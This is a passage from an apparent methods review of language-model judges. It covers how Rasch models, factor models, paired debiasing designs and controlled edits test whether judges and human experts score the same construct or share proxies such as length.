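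Severity matters less for choosing a judge than for using its scores. When Sunkavalli corrected each judge's severity and ranked the judges again by kappa, 16 pairs switched order. But the largest reversal was 0.029, smaller than the 0.107 that random corrections could produce. The test was not sensitive enough to rule out smaller effects.

### Halo

Analysts measure the halo effect, in which a general impression affects every score, by subtracting the scores the Rasch model predicts from the actual scores and checking whether the differences, called residuals, correlate across criteria. They correlate if, for example, a rater who scores an essay higher than predicted for grammar also tends to score it higher than predicted for argument and organisation.

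Sunkavalli's judges had an average residual correlation of 0.26 on the Brazilian essays, compared with 0.15 for the trained people who scored criteria on two of the English sets. The difference just exceeded the margin Sunkavalli had set in advance, which suggested that the judges showed more halo than people. But the two groups had scored different essays with different rubrics, so Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score the English essays on the same criteria as the people and fitted one Rasch model to everyone's scores.

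| English essays | Judges (median) | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The result reversed, with people showing more halo than the language models. Sunkavalli regards the question as open, because the people's halo figures rose from 0–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 when only the rater model changed and their scores stayed the same.

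A plausible explanation is that, with 11 judges and two people in the same model, θ mostly reflects what the judges think of an essay. If a person thinks more highly of an essay than the judges do, all of that person's residuals for it will be positive, which will appear as halo. When the model contains only the people, θ absorbs much of their general opinion. The high figures could therefore come from people responding to some overall quality that the judges miss, or equally from each person's private taste. Correlating one person's residuals with the other's would help to distinguish these explanations, because private taste would not produce a correlation.

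The prompt also affects halo. When six of the cheaper judges scored each competency of 125 Brazilian essays in a separate call, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This supports the suspicion that a language model scoring a whole rubric in one reply carries an impression, or just a number, from one criterion to the next. Halo also limits what the Rasch model can do with such ratings. Infit values on the Brazilian essays ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, far below 1 for some raters, because scores on the five competencies moved together more than the model predicts. Sunkavalli therefore treats the Rasch model as a description and checks the conclusions about severity against plain averages.

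### What calibration leaves behind

If judges and people differed only in their use of the scale, a correction based on a few human scores would make them agree. Sunkavalli tried this on the Brazilian essays. Without correction, the judges' typical error (the root mean square difference from the human score) was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average error lowered this to 167 when the average came from 10 essays, and to 160 when it came from 100. A linear correction, which also adjusts the spread of the scores, lowered it to 154.

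An error of 154 points is still very large, since giving every essay the average score would produce a typical error of about 180, the standard deviation of the human scores. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays had passing human scores but failed under Nova Lite's original scores. Subtracting the model's average error reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed despite having failing human scores.

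The remaining error is close to the minimum that the correlation allows. If a judge's scores correlate with human scores at 0.52, no linear correction can reduce its typical error below 180 × √(1 − 0.52²), or 154. The remaining error must come mainly from noise in the judge's scores, noise in the human scores, or a difference in what the two sets of scores measure.

The repeated scores make it possible to estimate the first of these. Sunkavalli divided the variance of the judges' scores into parts. The judges' agreement about how essays differ accounts for 14,552 squared points. Each judge's stable disagreements with the others about particular essays and topics add 3,716, and random variation between runs adds 1,877. Averaging three runs reduces the random part to 626. Two judges' averaged scores should therefore correlate at about 14,552 / (14,552 + 3,716 + 626), or 0.77.

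The judges agree with each other much better than with the human scores. If the property the judges share were exactly what the human scores measure, the reliability of the human scores would have to be about 0.52² / 0.77, or 0.35, to explain their low correlation with the judges. Reliability that low is poor but possible, because the scores come from websites that mark practice essays, and nobody knows who marked which essay. A second human score for each essay would settle whether the reliability is that low.

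Two trained people scored the English essays. Their scores correlate at between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the set, which estimates their reliability. The best judge's correlation with one of them ranges from 0.51 to 0.69. Suppose the judges' averaged scores have a reliability of about 0.9, as most did on the Brazilian essays. On the long narratives, where the best judge reached 0.69 and the second person 0.62, the correlation without random error would be 0.69 / √(0.9 × 0.62), or 0.92. That is close enough to 1 that the judge and the people may well be measuring nearly the same thing. But on the set where the best judge reached only 0.51, the same calculation gives at most 0.68. Random error can't explain a shortfall that large, and neither can severity, which doesn't affect correlations. On that set, even the best judge was probably responding in part to something other than what the people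 were scoring.

Jiao and colleagues' results for Chinese texts are more favourable. They fitted one Rasch model to the ratings of two examiners and ten language models, so the latent variable mostly reflected the language models' ratings. If the language models had shared a construct of their own, the examiners should have fitted badly, but they had the lowest infit values for overall scores, 0.58 and 0.60, compared with 0.70 to 1.41 for the language models.

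Jiao and colleagues interpret these low values as a possible sign that the examiners avoided high and low scores. They may be right, but one examiner's overall scores were as consistent across the four tasks as those of any language model. A simpler interpretation is that the examiners tracked the common variable most closely and the language models were noisier measures of the same thing. This is only modest evidence, because there were just 30 students and one of the examiners supplied the instructions and examples for the language models.

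### Which responses are hard to judge

People and models could agree on the quality of most responses but have difficulty scoring different ones. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,600 summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen open-weight models, all small enough to run locally, did the same.

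The researchers fitted separate Rasch models to the people's ratings and the language models' ratings, then calculated what they call *residual hardness*. For each summary and criterion, this is the average absolute difference between the actual ratings and the ratings the Rasch model predicts. If the predicted rating is 3.8 and three experts give 2, 4 and 5, the differences are 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2, and the hardness is about 1.07.

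| Panels | Correlation of estimated quality | Correlation of residual hardness |
|---|---|---|
| All eight people and all 17 judges | 0.371 | 0.089 |
| All eight people and the seven larger judges | 0.408 | 0.039 |
| Three experts and the seven larger judges | 0.688 | 0.092 |

On quality, the larger judges, with at least 7 billion parameters, agreed much more with the experts than with the mixed panel. Bavaresco and colleagues found the opposite for graded ratings, where models were closer to non-experts. Agreement on which cases were hard was close to zero in every comparison, and Cong and colleagues conclude that people and models can judge particular cases very differently even when their quality ratings correlate well.

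The low correlations for hardness are weaker evidence than they look, because an average of three residuals is a very noisy measure. Suppose the experts and the seven judges found exactly the same cases hard, and the residuals were independent and normally distributed. If the typical size of a residual varied between cases with a standard deviation of 15% of its mean, the expected correlation would be only about 0.15. If the standard deviation were 30% of the mean, it would be about 0.39. Cong and colleagues give no reliability estimate for hardness, so it is unclear how far the figure of 0.092 is below its possible maximum.

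Hardness also combines disagreement between raters with the distance between their ratings and the predicted rating. If all three experts give a 5 where the predicted rating is 3.8, the hardness is 1.2, more than in the example above, though the experts agree perfectly. This can easily happen because the Rasch model gives each summary one level of quality for all four criteria. A fluent summary that invents facts will get large residuals even if nobody finds it difficult to rate. Among the human experts, hardness closely tracked disagreement between raters, with correlations of about −0.83 to −0.87 between hardness and a weighted measure of local agreement. Among the language models, the correlations were only −0.37 to −0.62. The hardness scores may therefore not measure the same thing in the two panels.

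The differences between criteria are more robust, because each one averages over 1,600 summaries. Cong and colleagues called a case hard for a panel if its hardness was above that panel's median. For consistency, 75% of cases were hard for the models and 51% for the people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for the people. Between the experts and the larger judges alone, the gap on consistency was 26 percentage points.

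The researchers suggest that models find consistency difficult because they must check each claim against the article. That seems reasonable for models of at most 14 billion parameters, though much stronger judges might not have the same difficulty. Differences in strictness could also contribute. If some models score consistency strictly and others leniently, all of them will have large residuals on it, even when no particular summary is hard to check. But such differences explain little of the mismatch between individual cases, since adding a term for each rater and criterion to the Rasch model raised the overall correlation of hardness only to 0.122.

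Some of that mismatch is systematic, because it can be partly predicted from the text. Cong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise cases that were easy for people and hard for models, using the words, lengths and other surface features of the article and summary. Given one such case and one other case, it ranked them correctly 63% of the time, or 72% for relevance alone, compared with 50% for guessing. For consistency, the most useful features included the number of digits and negations in the summary, which fits the idea that the models struggled to check facts. Most of the mismatch remains unexplained, and the classifier does not show whether the models assessed a different property in these cases or assessed the same one poorly.

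## Can a latent variable model tell the construct from a proxy that both sides share?

Invariance tests, DIF tests and rater models are all designed to detect differences between the experts and the judge, which a shared proxy may not produce. If the experts and the judge give the same extra credit for length, their ratings will agree on every criterion and in every stratum. Some latent variable models are meant to separate the construct from errors that several raters share.

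### Separating trait from method

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced the oldest design for this purpose. The researcher measures several traits by several methods and compares the correlations. The methods can be different kinds of rater, such as the parents, peers and teachers in Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*. For a rubric, the traits would be criteria such as argument and grammar, and the methods would be a human expert and a language model judge. Marks for the same criterion should correlate across raters, and they should correlate more strongly than marks for different criteria, even when the same rater gave the latter.

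Suppose each mark has a variance of 1, with 0.5 coming from the essay's quality on the criterion, 0.2 from the rater's general impression of the essay, and 0.3 from noise. Suppose also that quality of argument and quality of grammar correlate at 0.4.

| Pair of marks | Correlation if the impressions are unrelated | Correlation if both raters have the same impression |
|---|---|---|
| Same criterion, different raters | 0.50 | 0.70 |
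| Different criteria, same rater | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Different criteria, different raters | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The design works well when the impressions are unrelated. Marks on different criteria correlate 0.20 higher when they come from the same rater, and this difference equals the variance due to the general impression. Dividing 0.20 by 0.50 also recovers the true correlation of 0.4 between argument and grammar.

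Now suppose both impressions depend entirely on length. Marks on different criteria then correlate equally whether they come from one rater or two, so the analyst finds no method effect. Agreement on the same criterion rises from 0.50 to 0.70, which looks like better validity. A bias shows up as a method effect only if the methods don't share it. This is why Campbell and Fiske wanted the methods to be independent, but it is doubtful whether a language model trained on human writing and human ratings is independent of human experts.

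Later researchers turned the design into factor models with one factor for each trait and one for each method. In 2000, Michael Eid proposed a version in which one method is chosen as the standard and has no method factor. The other methods' biases are modeled as departures from that standard. If the experts are the standard, the trait factor includes their biases.

### Why a fully shared error is invisible

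A simple model of several judges and several experts shows how much depends on the degree of sharing:

judge's rating = T + C + noise

expert's rating = T + λC + noise

T is the construct, and C is a shared error unrelated to T. If the shared proxy is length, C is how much longer or shorter an essay is than its quality would suggest. λ is the share of C that enters the experts' ratings. The noise is independent across raters.

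Two judges' ratings then have a covariance of V_T + V_C, where V_T and V_C are the variances of the construct T and the common error C. The covariance is V_T + λV_C for a judge and an expert, and V_T + λ²V_C for two experts. Let V_T = 1 and V_C = 0.5.

| Share of the error that experts carry (λ) | Two judges | Judge and expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
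| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the last row, every covariance is 1.5. A construct with a variance of 1.5 and no common error would produce the same covariances. T and C enter every rating only as the sum T + C, so neither a better statistic nor more essays, judges or experts of the same kind would separate them. The construct's variance is therefore not *identified*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it uniquely.

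If each rating also has a noise variance of 0.5, any two raters correlate at 0.75, whether they are people or models. The average of a very large panel would correlate with the construct at only 0.82, and a third of its variance would come from length.

A factor fitted to a panel's ratings is therefore best understood as the panel's consensus. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) define their latent variable as consensus, not correctness, and use it to predict which majority votes of a panel of judges are wrong. Their risk score combines the panel's uncertainty, how far each judge departs from what the other judges' verdicts predict, and how much the verdicts change under tests such as swapping the order of the two answers. They point out that the panel's uncertainty can stay low when the judges confidently make the same mistake.

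On MMLU questions, which have known answers, a 17-judge panel's majority vote was wrong 23% of the time overall and 6% of the time in the half of items with the lowest risk scores. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' preferences between chatbot answers, the vote went against the human preference 34% of the time overall and 20% of the time in the lowest-risk half. The score is useful for deciding which items a person should check, but a low score doesn't ensure that the panel's verdict matches the human preference.

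### Estimating how much of the error the experts share

The covariances are more informative when λ is not 1. If all experts carry the same share of the error, we can calculate the construct's variance from the covariances. For λ = 0.5, it is (1.5 × 1.125 − 1.25²) / (1.5 + 1.125 − 2 × 1.25) = 1, which is the correct value.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, extends this to reference ratings that carry different shares of the error. The method needs at least two judges and two sets of reference ratings:

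V_T = (K × P − M₁ × M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

K is the covariance between two judges, P is the covariance between the two reference sets, and M₁ and M₂ are the covariances between the judges and each set. Subtracting V_T from K gives the variance of the judges' common error. The analyst can then calculate each reference set's *contamination*, the correlation between its errors and that common error.

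Unlike Eid's approach, Sunkavalli's formula does not require deciding in advance which ratings are clean. In a simulation, the second reference set had a true contamination of 0.5. A method that treated the first set as clean estimated this correctly when the first set was clean, but gave about zero when the first set's contamination was 0.6. Sunkavalli's formula gave 0.50 throughout.

The formula fails when either reference set has a λ of exactly 1, as in the last row of the table, because the numerator and denominator are then both zero. A third reference set helps only if at least two of the three have a λ other than 1. Estimates also become unstable near this boundary. In one set of simulations, the standard deviation of the estimated contamination rose from 0.004 to 0.061 as the true value went from 0.98 to 0.99. Sunkavalli provides a screen that compares the denominator with its sampling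 error. It flagged 46% of simulated datasets at a contamination of 0.90 and all of them at 0.97. So the method works least well when experts share nearly all of the judges' error, which is when a user most needs a warning.

### Checking the estimator's assumptions

The formula assumes one common error, and that all judges respond to it with the same strength, and likewise to the construct. Sunkavalli offers three tests of these assumptions. Test A checks whether all pairs of judges have the same covariance, and needs at least three judges. Test B estimates the construct's variance from each pair of reference sets and checks whether the estimates match, which requires at least three sets. Test C compares pairs of judges from the same model family with pairs from different families, because related models may share biases.

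The thresholds for Tests A and B give a false alarm 5% of the time in simulated data that satisfy the model. The tests' power depends on the number of rated items and the strength of the violation, which here is a second common factor that affects some raters more than others.

| Test | Items | Power at strength 0.4 | Power at strength 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 23% | 91% |
| A | 2,000 | 93% | 100% |
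| B | 500 | 50% | 99% |
| B | 2,000 | 99% | 100% |

When the violation had a strength of 0.2, Test A detected it only 4% of the time with 500 items and 11% with 2,000, so a pass at those sample sizes is weak evidence against a mild violation.

Other violations pass all of the checks. If every judge and every expert in the λ = 0.5 example also carries a second proxy in full, with a variance of 0.3, the covariances rise to 1.8, 1.55 and 1.425, and the formula now gives a construct variance of 1.3. Sunkavalli proves that such a proxy leaves the contamination estimates unbiased and is harmless in that sense, though he warns that it inflates the construct's variance. For someone asking whether the raters measure the construct, this is the original problem, because the method counts an error that the two sides share equally as quality, even though it can estimate one that they share unequally.

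A bias that affects all the judges but not the reference ratings can make the reference ratings look cleaner than they are. In one simulation, it lowered the estimated contamination from 0.70 to 0.57. If the bias comes from model families, using only pairs of judges from different families removes it. But if it comes from a prompt that all the judges receive, no comparison within the panel can separate it from the common error. Sunkavalli therefore advises against using the estimator on panels with a shared prompt template. Researchers usually give every judge in a panel the same prompt, so this advice rules out many existing datasets.

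Sunkavalli tried Test A on only two real panels, and both failed. One was three people who had rated the coherence of 431 stories. The spread of their covariances was 0.589, above the threshold of 0.247. The other was six language models from six providers, which judged 499 answers to maths and science questions. Their spread was 0.175, above the threshold of 0.064. The models differed widely in how strongly their scores depended on whether an answer was correct, with loadings from 0.32 to 0.87. Judges who all assessed the same thing would also fail this test if some used a wider range of the rating scale than others.

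Sunkavalli also used the six models to see what happens when someone ignores a failed check. He built artificial reference sets with contaminations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The formula returned 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. He then divided each judge's scores by its loading, which he could calculate only because he knew which answers were correct. The estimates became 0.02, 0.27 and 0.56, which are in the right order and much closer to the true values. But the rescaled panel still failed Test A, and the interval around the middle estimate ran from −0.56 to 0.71. A standard factor model with free loadings did not recover the contaminations either. The estimator is therefore correct for data that satisfy its model, but nobody has yet found real ratings that do.

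If judges and reference raters all use short scales of ordered categories, such as 1 to 5, contamination is not identified, however many reference sets there are. Such ratings can be used to estimate the correlations between the underlying responses, but not the variances, which the formula requires. Sunkavalli gives an example in which the same correlations fit a contamination of 0.30 and one of 0.80. Finely graded reference ratings solve the problem in principle if there are at least three sets. But with three simulated judges modelled on the story raters and 431 items, the average estimated contamination of a set with none was 0.37. Most rubric studies have short scales on both sides, so they cannot use this method.

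### Verdicts on pairs of answers

Many judges compare two answers instead of grading one. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that such verdicts cannot separate quality from any fixed feature of the answers. They start from the standard model for comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, and add a term for the feature:

log odds of preferring a to b = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

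Here θ is an answer's quality, x is the feature, c is the judge's bias toward the feature, and κ is its bias toward whichever answer comes first. For verbosity, x is 1 for a wordy answer and 0 for a terse one.

Suppose a terse answer has a quality of 1.0 and a wordy one has a quality of 0.5, and the judge gives wordy answers a bonus of 1.0. Ignoring position, the log odds of preferring the wordy answer are 0.5 − 1.0 + 1.0 = 0.5, or a probability of 62%. A judge with no such bonus would give the same probability if the wordy answer's quality were 1.5. More generally, for any number δ, replacing quality θ by θ + δx and the bonus c by c − δ, where x is wordiness, leaves the probability for every pair unchanged, so only the apparent quality, θ + cx, is identified.

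Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of impossibility is well known in statistics, but they object that people who debias judges often report c as if they had estimated it from the data. They collected verdicts from four language models on 48 pools of answers. For each pool, they fixed c at different values, refitted everything else, and recorded the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model explains the verdicts. It stayed the same to four decimal places, even in the largest pools, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

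A judge's preference for the first answer is easier to estimate than its preference for verbose answers, because researchers can show the same pair in both orders and change only the position. If each answer exists in only one version, they can't vary its verbosity while keeping its content fixed.

### What a prior decides

Debiasing software still returns a single value of c, because it adds a *prior*, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. A common choice favours values of quality and bias near zero. Xu and colleagues derive what this does. Apart from some shrinkage towards zero,

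estimated c = covariance of apparent quality with x / variance of x

If wordy answers have an apparent quality 0.8 higher on average than terse ones, the estimate is close to 0.8, and the correction removes nearly the whole gap. This happens whether the judge overrates wordy answers or the wordy answers really are better, because quality and wordiness are unrelated under the prior.

When that assumption is true, the correction works well. Xu and colleagues assembled answers from true and false statements and added empty elaboration to some answers at random, so quality and wordiness were unrelated. They then measured what share of the five best answers in a pool of 30 could be recovered from each judge's verdicts. For five cheaper judges, the correction raised this share by 0.20 to 0.32. With Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.50 to 0.82. Most of the stronger models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude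 Opus 4.8, already found all five without the correction, though Xu and colleagues tested some of them on only one pool.

In simulations, the benefit shrank as the correlation between quality and the feature grew, and it became a loss at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. Real datasets fall on both sides of that point. In part of LLMBar, a benchmark designed to fool judges, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, although the longer answer was better only 13% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with the correct labels from 58% to 86%. Because the correction was learned from the labels, this result shows that length was misleading there, but it doesn't show that the verdicts alone could have revealed the problem.

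Correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries identified on SummEval, a collection of summaries with human scores, from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, where GPT-4 had ranked the answers, the corresponding share fell from 0.58 to 0.52. Xu and colleagues count both drops as harm because they consider length a legitimate sign of quality in these rankings. That may be right for the summaries, but the Nectar result is ambiguous. If GPT-4 overrates long answers, removing the same bias from another judge will reduce that judge's agreement with GPT-4 while making its ratings more accurate. The human scores on SummEval could have the same bias.

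Xu and colleagues suggest applying the correction only if the corrected model agrees with a few trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected model does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied the correction in pools where length legitimately mattered, and the true rate is probably below 6%. Where the correction would have helped, the rule applied it only 59% of the time, even with 40 comparisons. The rule also can't protect against a shared proxy. If the people who supply the trusted comparisons favor length as much as the judge does, the rule will tend to leave the judge's bias in place.

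### Writing the same content at two lengths

The better solution is to have the judge compare a terse and a wordy version of the same content. If both versions have the same quality, θ cancels, and the log odds of preferring the wordy version are c + κ or c − κ, depending on which comes first. Averaging over both orders leaves c. If a judge has no preference for position and chooses the wordy version 73% of the time, c is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

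Xu and colleagues analysed the same verdicts twice, once with a separate quality for each version and once with a common quality for both versions of the same content. They measured how much the log-likelihood, in natural log units (nats), varied as c moved up to one unit either side of its estimate. A difference of 3 nats means that one value of c makes the data about 20 times as probable as another.

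| Number of contents, each in two versions | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quality for each version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common quality for both versions | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

The paired analysis provides strong evidence about c even with eight contents. We can now estimate c without a prior, and with 40 contents, the estimate under a weak prior is within 0.09 of the estimate without one, on average. Stronger priors still pull the estimate towards zero, by 0.66 at the strongest setting, but this is ordinary shrinkage, which more data would reduce.

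The new information comes from the assumption that the two versions are equally good. This is reasonable for the empty elaboration in the experiment, but less so for an explanation that some readers would find helpful, because c would then include some real improvement in quality. The design also measures only the features that someone thought to vary. It estimates the effect of wordiness on the judge, not on the experts, so finding out whether they share the proxy would require showing the experts the same pairs.

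### How CARE picks out quality

Some methods use existing ratings to estimate quality and bias separately. To do this, they assume something that the ratings don't contain.

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) introduce confounder-aware aggregation, a way to combine the scores of a panel of judges. It models the scores as the result of one quality factor, several confounding factors such as verbosity, and direct links between some of the judges. They tested it with panels of 11 to 20 small models on 12 datasets with known ratings, labels or preferences. On the six datasets with numerical ratings, it had a lower error than every other method of combining scores they tested, including a plain average, whose error it reduced by 17% on average. On five of the other six datasets, one of its two variants had the highest accuracy.

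Those gains are real improvements in agreement with the reference ratings, but they don't show that CARE can find quality without labelled examples, because Zhao and colleagues used a labelled validation set to choose its settings. The two variants can also differ greatly in accuracy. On a set of preferences from Reddit users, one was right 70% of the time and the other 54%, while a simple majority vote was right 63% of the time.

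Extracting several factors also raises a problem that extracting one doesn't. Suppose three judges respond equally to quality but differently to length, and that quality and length are unrelated and each have a variance of 1.

| Judge | Loadings on quality and length | Loadings on two other factors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 and 0.0 | 0.8 and −0.6 |
| B | 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.1 and −0.2 |
| C | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.4 and 0.2 |

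The covariance of two judges' ratings is the product of their loadings on the first factor plus the product of their loadings on the second. For B and C, this is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 with the true factors and 1.54 − 0.04 = 1.5 with the other factors, which are mixtures of quality and length. Both sets of factors fit every pair of judges equally well, and there are infinitely many such mixtures.

To choose among them, the simpler variant of CARE assumes that the factors differ in strength and that their loadings are *orthogonal*, meaning that for any two factors, the products of each judge's two loadings sum to zero across the panel. This holds if, for example, some judges respond only to quality and the rest only to length. But if every judge rewards both, every product is positive, so the sum can't be zero. The assumption therefore excludes the most worrying kind of proxy, one that the whole panel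 rewards. Zhao and colleagues prove that small departures from orthogonality do little damage, but the departure caused by such a proxy can be large.

By default, CARE then labels the strongest factor, the one that explains the most shared variation, as quality, on the grounds that confounders are usually weaker or affect only some of the judges. In the example with three judges, if their noise is equal, this factor correlates at 0.87 with quality and 0.50 with length. If the judges had responded more strongly to length than to quality, the strongest factor would have mostly reflected length.

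Zhao and colleagues suggest two alternatives for when the default may fail. One is to choose the factor on which all the judges load about equally, but a widely shared proxy would also meet that condition. The other is to choose the factor that best matches a small set of human ratings, which would work if only the judges follow the proxy. The second variant of CARE uses patterns among three groups of judges to avoid the mixing problem, but this works only if the groups are independent once quality and the confounder are fixed. Without labelled examples, it still uses the strongest shared direction to identify which of its hidden states represent high quality.

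### What Bridge measures

Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, avoid the problem of naming the quality factor by defining it as human preference. Their method, Bridge, assumes that

judge's latent score = β × human latent score + γ × features

The features are measurable properties such as length, sentiment and the amount of bold text. Polo and colleagues derive a latent score from the probabilities the judge gives each possible rating, then use that score and the features to predict human ratings. Each γ estimates how much more the judge rewards a feature than people do. This correction is useful for predicting human ratings. Even without any features, the method brought six judges' ratings closer to human ones, using 20 to 320 human labels.

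A judge can reward a feature and still have a γ of zero for it. Suppose that β is 1 and that both people and the judge give longer answers a bonus of 0.5. Then γ is zero, because the shared proxy is already part of the human score. If people's bonus is 0.9 and the judge's is 0.5, γ is −0.4, the same as if people were indifferent to length and the judge penalised it by 0.4. Bridge identifies how far the two sides differ, but not how much either one rewards length. Polo and colleagues intend this, because they think corrections should be relative to human preferences when the aim is to match those preferences.

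Their findings on length illustrate the difference. γ for length was negative for all six judges on both datasets, so they conclude that language models favour brevity relative to people. For GPT-4o-mini, it was −0.43 on one dataset and −1.02 on the other. Yet Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time. Both results can be true if people like long answers even more than the model does, although the two studies used different material and measured slightly different features.

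The negative values could also arise because Bridge has no term for errors in the judge's latent score that are unrelated to the features. Suppose neither people nor the judge reward or penalize length, but length correlates at 0.5 with quality. People's scores track quality exactly, while the judge's scores contain an independent error with the same variance as quality. Length then helps predict the human scores because it carries information about quality that is missing from the judge's scores. In a linear version of Bridge, γ for length is −0.67, which wrongly suggests that the judge penalizes long answers.

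Polo and colleagues tested how well Bridge handles a curved relationship between the features and the judge's score, but not how well it handles this kind of error. They caution that their estimates are associations, because they never altered the answers. Having people and the judge rate two versions of the same content that differ in length would help settle the matter, because the judge's errors in assessing content could not then be mistaken for a penalty for length.

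## What can controlled edits and outside outcomes show that ratings cannot?

An experimenter can separate quality from a proxy such as length by editing the essays that raters score. If someone pads an essay without improving it, a rater that measures quality should give it the same score, while one that measures length should give it a higher score. If someone weakens the argument without changing the length, only the rater that measures quality should lower the score. Like the pairs of terse and wordy answers, these edits can expose a proxy that the model and the experts share, but only if the experts rate the edited versions too.

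### Two separate measures

Chen, Chen and colleagues turned this idea into two measures in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026). *Edit invariance*, which they call invariance, is the probability that a judge gives the same verdict after an edit that leaves the construct unchanged. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the judge changes its verdict after an edit that changes the construct.

A judge's score on either measure does not limit its score on the other. A judge that approves every text has perfect edit invariance and no sensitivity, and one that reverses its verdict whenever a text changes has the opposite scores. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination between these two useless extremes is possible. Many published bias tests check only that formatting, answer order or length does not sway a judge, so a judge could pass all of them without responding to quality.

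Sensitivity to substantive edits and stability under harmless ones must be measured on the same judge at the same settings. If an analyst uses a cut-off to turn the judge's grades into verdicts, changing the cut-off can make the verdicts change more often after both kinds of edit. An analyst who measured only sensitivity could then mistake erratic verdicts for better detection of substantive edits.

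### Overstated scientific claims

The construct in their experiment was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. A language model took sentences that matched their evidence and made one small edit to each. Some edits widened a claim's *scope*, the set of cases it covers, for example by changing "some" to "all". Others raised its *strength*, how firmly it is stated, such as by changing "may improve" to "improves". Control edits changed only the formatting, the register or the order of clauses.

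After a second model had checked the edits, three people judged whether each edit had worked. They saw the original and edited sentences with the evidence, without knowing which was the original, and said which sentence, if either, claimed too much. An edit stayed in the experiment only if most of the annotators saw the intended effect and they agreed at least 75% of the time on edits of that type. Of 478 pairs, 342 remained. Without this step, the experiment would have tested whether one model agreed with another about what counts as overstatement.

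Seven judges from other model families, all small or inexpensive models, then graded sentences from four domains. For each judge, the researchers chose a cut-off at which at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after control edits. At these cut-offs, the judges on average kept their verdicts after 94.5% of control edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim overstated. The latter rate ranged from 9% for Llama 4 Scout to 56% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

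| Edit | What it changes | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring domain | Scope | 44.5% |
| One observation restated as a general property | Scope | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Condition removed | Strength | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | Strength | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | Strength | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | Neither | 8.4% |
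| Register changed | Neither | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | Neither | 2.9% |

The judges changed their verdicts after 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits, a gap of 12.1 percentage points (95% interval 5.2 to 18.9). All seven judges changed their verdicts more often after scope edits, though for one the gap was only 0.3 points. The annotators agreed about equally well on both kinds of edit (90% and 89%), so strength edits were not harder for people to recognise. If experts give both kinds equal weight when they rate, these judges' ratings reflect a somewhat different concept of overstatement, in which a missing "may" counts for less.

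The effects of the edits do not divide entirely cleanly between scope and strength, however. Removing a condition had more effect than two of the four scope edits. After seeing the results, Chen and colleagues also tried grouping the edits by whether they change an explicit statement of scope or only a word of modality or degree. This grouping explained 50% of the variation between edit types, compared with 40% for the original, so the judges may simply respond less to small words.

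The low average sensitivity depends partly on the cut-offs. A judge might give an overstated claim a lower grade, but not one low enough to change the verdict. Some judges used so few grades that the researchers had little choice of cut-off. GLM-4.7 Flash had only two usable cut-offs, and at the one reported, it kept 97.9% of its verdicts after control edits and changed 16.8% after the other edits. With finer grades, it might have been more sensitive at a cut-off that kept 90% of verdicts after control edits. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had nine usable cut-offs and still missed 44% of the overstated claims, so coarse grading can't fully explain the low sensitivity.

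The researchers also say in their abstract that asking a model to be accurate has opposite effects on scope and strength. The body of the paper lists that experiment as not yet measured, so the claim is still a prediction.

### Would experts have changed their verdicts?

The human annotators and the judges did different tasks. The annotators compared two sentences side by side, which makes a missing "may" easy to spot. The judges gave separate verdicts on the original and edited versions, and sensitivity compares those verdicts. The experiment also kept only the edits that most annotators had recognised, so the annotators' success on them was guaranteed.

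The experiment is therefore good evidence that the seven judges often fail to detect overstatement, by a standard that people set. It does not compare the judges' construct with that of experts who rate one sentence at a time. If such experts changed their verdicts after 90% of the overstating edits and 5% of the control edits, the judges' 31.9% would be strong evidence that the judges measure something else, or measure the same thing much more weakly. If the experts changed their verdicts after only 35% of the overstating edits, experts and judges would have much the same weakness, and high agreement between them would partly reflect it.

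Even if experts and a language model change their verdicts equally often after edits, they may not be measuring the same construct. Experts might change their verdicts mostly when a hedge is removed, and the model mostly when "some" becomes "all". Comparing the constructs requires knowing how each side responds to each type of edit, and preferably to each sentence.

### Edits that change more than intended

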